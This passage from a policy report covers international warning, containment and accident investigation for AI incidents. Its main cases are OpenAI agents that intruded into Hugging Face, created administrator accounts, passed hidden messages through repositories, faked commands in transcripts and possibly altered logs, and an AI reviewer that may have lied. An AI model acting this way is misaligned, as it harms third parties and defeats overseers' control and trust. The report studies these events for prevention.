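| Flash Crash | Under half an hour for most of the fall and recovery | Too late |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | About an hour | Too late |
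| Hugging Face intrusion | 58 hours | 34 hours left |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | 52 days | More than 7 weeks left |

Some harm outlasts the event. Stolen passwords, for example, work until someone cancels them, so a late warning can still be useful after a break-in that took an hour. But nobody should design a diplomatic channel to interrupt something as fast as the Slammer worm.

### What would shorten the delay

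A government can save days by sending a notice before anyone knows the cause. Hugging Face did this publicly on 16 July, but its early guesses about the model were wrong, and a foreign government that received them might have started looking for criminals. The sender can reduce this risk by reporting what the victim's records show and leaving the cause blank.

Early notices also take up responders' time. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. Any time those staff spent with diplomats would have delayed this work. Arnold and Llerena argue that incidents like this one may allow a relaxed reporting timetable, so that companies can concentrate on stopping the harm. That makes sense for a full report meant to help regulators learn, but a foreign victim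 needs the network addresses immediately, and a liaison officer who isn't working on the fix can send them.

Pre-written messages save less time than early notices, because drafting takes hours at most. They are more valuable for corrections. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no false-alarm message ready and staff checked with federal officials before sending one. Two governments that agree on a warning template should write a retraction template at the same time.

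The Hawaii employee had been delegated the authority to send the alert alone. Such delegation removes the wait for a senior official, but it also lets mistakes go out just as quickly. That risk is worth taking for warnings between states if the delegated power is narrow. A duty officer could send technical signs and protective steps after one hour unless a superior objects, but would need approval to name a culprit or ask another country to shut something down. A false technical warning wastes a few hours of a foreign technician's time, while delegated authority to disconnect a power grid or strike back could do irreversible damage.

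Junior staff can also misuse delegated authority by doing nothing, as OpenAI's on-call responders did when they let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI now plans to require staff to escalate when fixed triggers occur, including attempts by a model to get round its boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also decide in advance who can pause a system and who coordinates notices to affected parties. Governments could likewise list events that a duty officer must pass on, even if they look harmless.

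Contact points could also exchange automatic alerts. Software in one country would notify the other as soon as a developer's monitoring found an agent in a foreign network, which would cut the time for assessment and decision from days to seconds. But monitoring large numbers of records produces many errors. Anthropic's review covered about 481 million records. If software checked that many and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would send about 480 false alerts, and an official who spent ten minutes on each would need 80 hours to clear them.

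A more serious danger is that the receiving country's systems also react automatically. Suppose an American alert lists an internet address and Chinese software blocks it at once. The address belongs to a cloud company that American hospitals also use, so American software treats the block as an attack and blocks Chinese traffic. A similar loop occurred in the Flash Crash, when high-frequency trading firms passed more than 27,000 futures contracts back and forth in 14 seconds while together buying only about 200 more than they sold. Automatic alerts are much safer if they can only wake a person and both countries have a rule that no alert triggers a block by itself.

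Regular drills would show which step is slow if someone records when each message leaves one desk and reaches the next. Some drills should take place on weekends. Hugging Face's intrusion happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Drills can also cause accidents. Hawaii's false alarm began as an unannounced exercise at a change of shift, and the recorded message included the words "this is not a drill". In an international exercise, every message therefore needs an unmistakable label, and the militaries on both sides need advance notice.

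All of these measures except drills mainly shorten the steps after detection. If those steps had taken one hour in July but detection had still taken 199 hours, the warning would have arrived almost six days after the intrusion ended. If detection had taken 24 hours and the later steps another 24, the warning would have arrived about ten hours before the intrusion ended.

### Are hotlines pointless at machine speed?

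Critics of hotlines can argue that a call between governments will come too late to stop an AI system from doing harm. This is largely right for the top three rows of the last table. An attack that takes ten minutes leaves no time for a call, and a slower one may still change its methods faster than two governments can exchange messages. On this view, money for duty officers would be better spent on repairing software and building automatic brakes. The argument is much weaker for the intrusion into Hugging Face, and wrong for the wiki.

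The main reply is that a hotline matters most after the damage, when a government is deciding whether to retaliate. In Schneier's thought experiment, the July agents belong to a Chinese company, and the crisis comes from how Washington would interpret the intrusion. Stopping the agents an hour earlier would not have removed that danger. People make decisions about retaliation, often slowly. The United States took seven months just to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry.

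Retaliation can also be quick. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building it said housed Hamas hackers, within days of a cyberattack it said it had blocked. The two sides were already exchanging fire, which made the decision easier, but rival powers might also be in a confrontation when an AI agent escapes. OpenAI needed nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible, and an angry government might not wait that long. The accused government could still call within the hour to say that it had not ordered an attack, was searching its companies' systems and would report again at a fixed time. Such a call would prove little, but the promise to report back would give cautious officials on the other side a reason to ask for a delay.

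This reply holds only if people still make the decision. If a state programs its systems to counterattack as soon as they detect an intrusion, officials can only call afterwards to try to stop the next exchange. The understanding on human involvement that Bessent described in November would help preserve time for a call, but no text has been published, so it is unclear whether it covers automatic counterattacks on computer networks.

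## Joint response to an AI system out of control

After a warning arrives, someone has to stop the system, and the people who can do it may work for several companies in several countries. In the incidents disclosed in 2026, developers could shut down their own agents. But plans for stopping a system that runs on other people's machines abroad come mostly from research papers and from exercises where officials respond to simulated crises.

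### Six steps and who controls them

In the invented case behind the sample warning to Ningbo, an American company's escaped agent is breaking into container ports from rented servers in three countries, say Germany, Brazil and China. The company has stopped the copies on its own machines, but it depends on others to stop those on the rented servers.

| Step | Who can do it | What happens when that power lies abroad |
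|---|---|---|
| Confirm the event | The developer, from its logs | Other governments know only what the developer or its government tells them |
| Find where the system runs | Cloud providers, which know who rents each machine, and network operators, which see the traffic | Formal legal requests between countries can take months |
| Isolate machines and revoke access | Cloud providers, and whoever issued the passwords and keys the agent is using | The host state has to act, or let the provider act |
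| Protect likely targets | Port operators, with advice from national cybersecurity teams | Other states can warn the operators but not give them orders |
| Check for copies | Whoever runs each machine, using signs supplied by the developer | Each state searches its own networks and decides what to report |
| Restore services | The operators | A country that reconnects too early can put the others at risk |

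An operator in Ningbo can see an intruder but cannot tell whether anyone is directing it, so it depends on the developer to confirm that an AI system has escaped. Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies have no shared way to analyse loss of control and do not agree on its best warning signs. Tests before release are of limited help, because a model may behave differently in real use. *AI Emergency Preparedness* proposes stationing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. An auditor could confirm an escape the same day, though Beijing would still need Washington to pass the news on.

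When responders look for the servers, the owner of a machine can matter as much as its location. If the German server belongs to an American cloud provider, one call to the provider's headquarters may identify the account. A 2018 American law also lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that American providers store abroad. If the server in China belongs to a Chinese provider, only the Chinese government can get the same information quickly. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track large computing resources, which would shorten the search. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that controls on training new models matter much less once a dangerous model exists, which is a reason to concentrate on systems that are already running.

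Isolating a machine means cutting it off from the network while leaving its disks intact so that investigators can examine them. A provider can usually suspend a suspicious account under its contract with the customer, without waiting for a court. It may hesitate if the account belongs to a real business whose password the agent has stolen, since that business could sue. Governments could reduce this hesitation by protecting providers from such lawsuits when they act in good faith on an official request.

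Developers can make this step easier before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research recommends controlling where an AI system is used, what its surroundings let it do, and what it has permission to do. An agent that manages one port's timetable, for example, doesn't need an administrator's password for the whole network. If it never had one, responders have one fewer to cancel. Developers can also apply these controls without first settling how capable the model is.

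Protecting the ports is familiar work for cybersecurity emergency teams, but finding every copy is harder. In July, OpenAI needed more than a week to find the last version still running, even though it was searching only within the company and had every reason to be thorough. In the port case, three governments would each have to search, and none could check the others' results.

Responders also need a shared timetable for restoring services. If Hamburg reconnects to shipping companies' computers before Santos has finished its search, a copy of the AI system in Santos could reach Hamburg again. Gruetzemacher suggests running restored systems in a "safe mode" with limited functions until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

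Nobody has authority over all six steps. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry to deal with this. A public authority would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, while those that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

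The registry could show, for example, that a cloud provider was waiting for a government order while the government expected the provider to act alone. But the registry needs a public authority that all participants answer to, and the United States, Brazil and China have no such authority in common. Rival governments would also be reluctant to file plans that showed which systems they would protect last. They could more easily exchange a short list of actions each would take in the first hours after a request, such as suspending an account or preserving a disk.

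### Matching the measures to the danger

Officials also need to decide how much disruption an incident justifies. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. It sorts loss of control into three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold American agencies use for a national-level event.
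- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible.
- *Strict loss of control* ends in human extinction.

The July intrusion would almost certainly count as a deviation, but even a deviation could set rival powers against each other. The gap between the second and third degrees is also enormous, so "bounded" has to cover everything from a national disaster to a catastrophe that humanity barely survives.

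Gruetzemacher's taxonomy focuses more on what responders should do and covers only catastrophic cases. If regaining control is impossible, there is no response to plan, so governments should invest beforehand in making such cases recoverable. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, the response depends on whether the system is working against human control or the loss of control is accidental, as when many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them.

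| Class | Accidental loss of control | System working against human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant disruption to infrastructure | Automatic off-switches and limits within one organisation | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; dividing up national networks | Shutting down networks and computing centres, with other countries' help |
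| 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These trip automatically and are easy to reset, and stock exchanges, nuclear reactors and electricity grids already have them. For a system that resists control, he prefers deliberate steps that officials authorise at progressively higher levels and keep in place until they have verified that the danger is over. If they lifted the measures before removing the system, they would face the same emergency again.

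Responders may not know which column applies. METR needed weeks and full access to the agents' recorded reasoning to explain their behaviour in July. It therefore makes sense to begin with measures that suit both columns, such as isolating known machines and cancelling passwords. Gruetzemacher also wants systems to be disconnected if a circuit-breaker fails. That is sensible for a test server, but it could be dangerous for a hospital that relies on the same cloud provider.

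Under his rule for moving up a class, the incident should do at least roughly as much damage as the measures. If officials counted only damage already done, they would wait too long. Suppose that shutting down a group of data centres costs $1 billion and that not doing so carries a 5% chance of $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a shutdown that reliably prevented it would be worthwhile before any harm had occurred. These figures are invented, and in a real emergency the main dispute would be over the probability of harm.

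The scale doesn't fit the port case well, because the incident is technically small but needs three governments to respond. Isolating a few rented servers barely disrupts any infrastructure, which suggests Class 0, but Gruetzemacher introduces help from other countries only at Class 1. He acknowledges the lack of international coordination as one of the framework's most significant limitations, and writes that no single nation could manage a widely distributed system without "cooperation or violations of other nations' sovereignty".

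### Could one country stop a system everywhere?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines how the United States might act alone and quickly against an AI system that had spread worldwide and threatened human survival. It considers three options and finds serious problems with all of them.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse and modern devices have some protection. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take some 150 detonations. The attack would also cripple the power and communications that people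 would need to respond, and other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike.

Shutting down the internet to contain an AI system would be difficult because the internet has no central off-switch. Many companies control its main routes, and most of the largest are probably outside the United States. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer considers the system that translates website names into numerical addresses a more practical target, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. But copies of its records would keep most names working for about a day. Even a successful shutdown would only slow the AI system or stop it from spreading, and people would have to remove it without the internet. Finance, public safety and industrial control would suffer in the meantime.

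The third option is to release other software against the AI system, either to compete with it for computing power or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work, partly because governments could give the software whole data centres to run on. But it remains speculative. Software built to find and delete the AI system might need as much independence as its target, and its makers could lose control of it too. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the RAND paper before publication, would save such tools for the clean-up, because they don't cut off what the system depends on.

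Vermeer chose these options because a country could in theory use them without lengthy coordination, but the analysis mostly shows how much foreign help they would need. An internet shutdown depends on companies abroad, and the nuclear option requires other nuclear powers to believe an American explanation within minutes. Vermeer concludes that coordination before a crisis would allow better options, such as local and national shutdowns by several countries at once, and that preventing such an event is far better than responding to one.

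### How officials responded in exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a fictional crisis over two rounds.

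In the first round, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The second round added a competing model with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download its weights, so the government lost the leverage it had over the first developer.

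Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account. National agencies also lacked a baseline review of which critical systems were most exposed, so ministers could not decide what to protect first. Participants wanted international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They also discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries.

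The exercises concerned criminals misusing a model, so they provide little evidence about whether officials could contain a system that no human was directing. The second round is closer to that case because it also leaves the government with no company it can order to stop the system.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, tested a scenario much closer to loss of control. They ran the two-hour exercise four times, with participants playing the US president's top national security advisers. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack from an unknown source hit the United States. About a week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

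The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. This supports the earlier point about quickly telling a rival that an attack was an accident. The players also wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, but said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. The government could learn what the agents were doing only from the owners of affected networks.

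Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn, because in the scenario the agents had spread across the world before anyone identified them. This is a good argument for acting early, but weak evidence that every escaped system would be unstoppable.

### Acting on another state's territory

Suppose that Brazil's government does not answer, and American officials could disable the server there remotely. States disagree about whether international law would allow this. Britain holds that no specific rule prohibits merely entering another country's computers, although other rules limit what a state may do there. France considers that unauthorised entry into French systems may violate its sovereignty. If the Americans disabled the server, they would be interfering in Brazil without permission, much as the escaped agent had interfered with the ports.

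Shipping offers a partial precedent. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. A treaty followed in 1969. It lets coastal states act against a foreign ship on the high seas after an accident that threatens serious pollution. They must keep the measures proportionate, pay compensation if they go too far, and consult the state where the ship is registered before acting, except in extreme urgency. Those conditions would suit AI, but the treaty covers action on the high seas, which no state owns, and the server is on Brazilian territory.

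Governments have cooperated against harmful software before. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out. That April, they used the network to send an update that removed the malware from infected machines, including machines in countries that had taken no part. Few governments wanted to defend Emotet's operators. Acting against an AI company backed by a foreign government would be much harder.

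Prior consent would avoid most of the legal argument. A state could agree to let a provider suspend an account or preserve a disk at a foreign government's request, while keeping the right to refuse anything more disruptive. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends preparing such tools in advance for particular situations, because improvising everything would probably take too long. With the tools already drafted, states would only have to decide during the emergency whether to use them.

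A state may also refuse to shut down a system because it would bear most of the cost. In another invented example, closing a data centre would cost the host country $200 million but prevent $50 million in damage there and $400 million in other countries. The world would gain $250 million overall, but the host would lose $150 million. Other governments could offer to cover the host's loss, much as the nuclear Assistance Convention lets states agree on reimbursement for help.

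Offering money won't persuade a government that believes its system is under control or considers it too valuable to stop. The RAND Europe exercises suggest that even democratic governments would hesitate to act against a company they had funded. If the government won't stop the system, other states could block its traffic, close its accounts with their own cloud providers and disconnect exposed services. They could do all of this at home, so it carries less risk of escalation than a strike on a foreign data centre, which the owner could reasonably treat as an act of war.

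Accepting help from a rival can be just as difficult. After the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, Russia waited four days before accepting British and Norwegian help. All 118 men aboard died, though accepting help sooner might not have saved them, because those who survived the explosions probably lived only a few hours. When a Russian mini-submarine became trapped off Kamchatka in August 2005, Russia soon asked for foreign help, although it still had military secrets to protect. A British remote-controlled vehicle cut the submarine free with all seven crew alive.

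If Chinese technicians find a complete copy of the American model on the server in China, they could keep it, a problem that a sunken submarine does not pose in the same form. A promise to delete the copy would be hard to verify, so the American company may prefer that nobody in Beijing know what is on the disk. Washington could still ask China to disconnect the server immediately and leave the disk for later talks. The talks on incident response that Egan and colleagues propose could include practice with harmless test software, which would show, before a real model was at stake, how far each side was willing to go.

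### Telling the public and ending the emergency

If ports close, people will want an explanation within hours. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an online forum post, asks who should decide that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who should speak to the public during a flood of false messages. No institution has a mandate to do either for every country. After the port closures, each government could give its own citizens the same short list of confirmed facts and make no claim about motive until the evidence was available.

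Shamir and colleagues report that, in the European exercises, specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. For example, a port needs to know which connections to close, and a lorry driver needs to know whether to come to work. Developers should not announce that an incident is over while governments are still searching, because operators may reconnect too soon.

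It is difficult to decide when an emergency of this kind is over. The World Health Organization usually declares an Ebola outbreak finished after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the disease's longest incubation period. A copied AI model has no equivalent period, because the file can sit unused on a disk for years, so a month without activity is encouraging but weak evidence that the emergency has ended.

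One workable answer is to end each measure separately. The port operators could reopen once they had searched their own systems and changed their passwords, while cloud providers kept looking for the agent's file fingerprints for months. Temporary measures should expire unless a government renews them, as the WHO's temporary recommendations do, so that an emergency doesn't become an excuse for permanent restrictions. But automatic expiry could also lift measures too early, a risk Gruetzemacher warns about. Frequent reviews with published reasons would be a reasonable compromise for public restrictions, but a known copy of the system should stay disconnected regardless of any deadline.

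Usually, the developer's government will want to declare the emergency over before other states do, and the hardest-hit country will want to wait the longest. Each can decide for itself when to lift its restrictions, once all the affected states have exchanged the results of their searches. A state that doubts another's search can keep blocking connections from that country.

### Is it too early to plan?

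The case against planning now is that the most frightening scenarios involve abilities that no known system has. Vermeer, for example, assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers and affect the physical world on a large scale. A plan for such a system may be wrong in almost every detail. Preparing could also create dangers, since a government with legal power to shut down networks in an AI emergency might use it against protesters. Some governments already cut off the internet during protests and elections.

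The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats loss of control as a real risk that is likely to emerge gradually, though it acknowledges that people in AI policy often see it as closer to science fiction. If the risk does emerge gradually, monitoring could give responders time to act. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that, even without a catastrophe, damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, so a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how well it copes with them.

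The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence that planning is not premature, because responding to them already required most of the six steps. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face went through nearly all of the steps between themselves, and the Medicare case also involved a foreign government. Neither response required a theory of superintelligence, and a current list of contacts and a clear division of responsibilities would have helped in both cases.

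The same incidents give much less reason to plan widespread shutdowns. OpenAI could still stop its agents, and no published account shows that they copied their own weights and ran independently elsewhere. Governments therefore have good reason to prepare account suspensions and joint searches now, while keeping emergency powers over whole networks narrow and subject to court review. Waiting for a clearer danger would be risky because, according to Somani and colleagues, containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

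## Investigating an AI accident across borders

Once responders have contained an AI system, the affected governments need to know what caused the accident, and each needs a reason to believe the explanation. Airline crashes raise the same problem, because an aircraft built in one country and owned in a second may crash in a third. Governments have had common rules for investigating crashes since 1951.

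### How Annex 13 works

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains it. Under the current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), an investigation's only aim is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion "blame or liability". Police and courts can still pursue the people responsible, but must do so separately.

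The state where an aviation accident happens, called the state of occurrence, leads the investigation. Its investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator and have unrestricted access to the evidence. It can delegate all or part of the work to another state. If it neither investigates nor delegates, the state where the aircraft is registered can ask in writing to take over, followed by the states of the operator, designer and manufacturer, in that order. If the state of occurrence doesn't reply within 30 days, the state that asked should investigate with whatever information it has, though it gains no right to enter the crash site.

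The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture can each appoint an accredited representative to the investigation, with advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. Representatives can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, help read the flight recorders and discuss the findings. They may not reveal what they learn without the lead state's consent. If a state has none of these roles but lost citizens in the crash, its expert can only visit the site, see facts cleared for release, follow progress and receive the final report.

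Investigators must keep cockpit voice recordings and witness statements out of other proceedings, such as prosecutions, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones. Without that protection, witnesses might stop talking openly.

According to an ICAO fact sheet, the lead state sends ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days and may mark it confidential. For accidents that attract unusual public attention, the current edition recommends publishing a preliminary report by the same deadline. Participating states later get 30 days, or 60 if they ask, to comment on the draft final report. The lead state must either include the substance of their comments or, if those states wish, append the comments to the report. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue a progress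 statement on each anniversary. A state that receives a safety recommendation doesn't have to comply, but it has 90 days to say what it is doing in response or why it will do nothing.

### Iran investigates its own missile strike

On 8 January 2020, Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Fox and Van Themsche (2021) count 55 Canadians among the dead in *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, a statement by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB). Iran at first denied responsibility. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, writes in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* that Iran had to concede after Canada announced its intelligence findings. Iran still led the investigation because it was the state of occurrence,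 even though its own forces had fired the missiles.

According to the TSB's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002*, the flight recorders did not reach specialists in Paris until July, more than six months later. Iran published its final report in March 2021, after 14 months. It blamed an air defence unit for mistaking the airliner for a threat, but treated the military's actions as outside the investigation's scope. The TSB disagreed with excluding them, because this left out much of what other countries most wanted to know.

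Canada had only the limited rights of a state that had lost citizens. It gained further access to the investigation when Ukraine appointed a TSB expert as a technical adviser in February 2021. The Forensic Team that wrote the Canadian government's report could not use anything the TSB had learned, because Annex 13 did not allow the TSB to share it. This confidentiality rule encourages states to cooperate, but here it also kept evidence from investigators who had good reason to distrust the state leading the investigation.

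In March 2026, ICAO adopted changes to address conflicts of interest. New guidance suggests that a state with a conflict delegate the investigation, invite ICAO or other states to observe, or publish verified facts early. Chakib's *Proposed Amendment to Annex 13* describes a proposed note on the duty to investigate even after a suspected attack. The changes apply from November 2028, but delegation remains voluntary, so a government in Iran's position could still keep control of the investigation.

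### Ukraine hands over the MH17 investigation

Ukraine had made the opposite choice in 2014. On 17 July, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, most of them Dutch. Within a week, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Dutch Safety Board. Because Ukraine was fighting a war in the area, many people would have dismissed its own findings as propaganda.

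Access remained a problem after the delegation because armed separatists controlled the crash site, and recovery of the wreckage began only in November. The board published its final report in October 2015, after nearly 15 months. It concluded that a Buk surface-to-air missile had brought the aircraft down, but did not identify who had fired it. Investigators in a separate criminal case traced the launcher to a Russian military brigade, and a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022. Russia disputed the findings of both investigations.

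The board also criticised Ukraine for leaving the airspace above the fighting open. This is good evidence of the board's independence, since Ukraine had given it the investigation. The board's recommendations had less effect than they should have. The Forensic Team found that Iran failed to take account of them when it kept the airspace over Tehran open in 2020.

### The aviation roles in an AI accident

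In the Hugging Face intrusion, American companies filled nearly every role, so Annex 13's way of dividing work between states would hardly have mattered. It would have been useful if Hugging Face and its servers had been in France.

| Aviation | Equivalent in the French version | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | France, where the harm happened | The agents were running in the United States |
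| State of design | The United States, where OpenAI developed the models | Other developers may modify a model after its release |
| State of manufacture | The United States, where OpenAI connected the models to tools and a test | Some of the software came from outside suppliers |
| State of the operator | The United States, because OpenAI ran the agents | With a commercial product, the operator is often a customer |
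| State of registry | None | No international register of models exists |
| Flight recorder | OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face's server logs | Two companies in two countries hold them |
| Wreckage | The affected servers and the model itself | The developer can switch off or change the model |

France could reconstruct what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers, but not why. If the United States led, France might suspect it of protecting an American company. It would be better for France to lead with a right to evidence held in America, or for both to delegate the investigation to a third country. The first option has a precedent in aviation, where any state must give the lead state relevant information on request. Annex 13 also began to cover certified drones on 26 November 2026. For these, the evidence includes the data link and the remote pilot's control station, which may be far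 from the wreckage.

The agents' transcripts are the closest thing to a flight recorder. They include the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. Investigators can learn more from these than from a cockpit recording, though a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour. Transcripts are also easier to corrupt. METR found faked commands in about 7% of them, all apparently small trials of the technique. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to machines running it, and METR could not rule out that they had altered the board. Developers could avoid much of this trouble by sending time-stamped records to storage that agents cannot change.

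### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total.

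For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With the extra time, the investigators discovered on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

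OpenAI withheld access to the research model that had done most of the damage, saying it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the scope and terms of the work. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim in the public version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from omissions disclosed in the report.

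| | Annex 13 | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A legal duty | A voluntary agreement |
| Scope | The investigating authority decides | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI |
| Access | Unrestricted, by right | Wide but by invitation, without the main model |
| Other states | Up to four have full rights to take part | No provision |
| Control over publication | The lead state, after consultation | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
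| First report | Within 30 days of the accident | 46 days after the attack began |
| Final report | Within 12 months if possible | No second stage agreed |
| Remedies | Recommendations, with replies in 90 days | Outside the agreed scope |

METR's report is comparable to a good preliminary report. It established basic facts quickly, 28 days after the agreement. But it left out the questions most useful for preventing another accident, including how training produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Critics have also argued that a report the company could edit should not count as independent. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction.

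### Proposals for an AI accident board

According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigations go further, with outside researchers tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies address the cause. That could take weeks or months, so a narrower investigation could publish the basic facts first. This would resemble Annex 13's two reports, but both investigations would still depend on the developer's consent unless a law required them.

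Ortega would give an American agency the legal power to query a model involved in an accident extensively, see some of its internal workings and obtain documents. The agency could then order every relevant developer to make improvements, not just the one that had the accident. American aviation splits these jobs between the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates and recommends, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which makes the rules. Combining the jobs would speed up repairs, but the agency might then have to investigate the failure of its own rules, so a separate board would be more credible, especially abroad.

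The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for a National Algorithms Safety Board since 2016. The United States created a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. In a 2024 report, the board severely criticized Microsoft's security failures after a Chinese-linked group broke into government email accounts. But it had no power to demand evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025, in the middle of another investigation. An AI board would need a legal right to demand evidence and legal protection against the dismissal of its members during an investigation.

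Ideas for an international board are much less developed. Wei and Heim note that in 2023 a UN advisory group called for global incident reporting, but such a system could collect reports without investigating anything. A modest alternative would be to follow aviation, where ICAO sets the rules and normally leaves investigations to national or regional bodies. Governments could agree on similar rules for AI and keep a list of bodies willing to take on delegated investigations.

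### Secrecy, repeatability and expertise

Annex 13 protects aircraft manufacturers' trade secrets by giving investigators wide access while restricting what they may disclose. The same approach could address AI developers' objection that an investigator would see their trade secrets. OpenAI showed the investigators more than 1,000 transcripts that it said were unredacted, so secrecy did not prevent a useful investigation. But an outside researcher such as Simon, who had to work from published accounts, cannot check how the investigators selected their evidence.

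Secrecy is a much better argument against admitting a rival government to the investigation. Washington would probably not let a Chinese representative read an American developer's training records, and Beijing would refuse an American representative the same access to a Chinese developer's records. A neutral country's investigators could examine the secret material and give the rival only the facts needed to judge the findings. Those facts must include whether any person directed the agents, because knowing this is essential to preventing retaliation. Investigators can establish it without assigning legal blame.

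A second objection is that investigators may be unable to reproduce an AI accident, since a model can respond differently to the same instructions. Air accident investigators never repeat the crash either. They work from recordings and test parts of their explanation. With AI, they can rerun a recorded situation many times in a sealed environment. If an agent misbehaves with probability q on each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

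1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, investigators have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 runs and about a 95% chance in 300, so failing to reproduce it in 100 runs proves little. Rerunning more than 1,000 interacting agents would be far harder, and possibly dangerous. In the Hugging Face investigation, however, the immediate obstacle was that METR could not use the main model at all. A duty to preserve the model and let investigators test it would remove that obstacle.

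The shortage of independent experts is harder to fix. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as immature, and METR depends on good relations with the companies it examines. METR's three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

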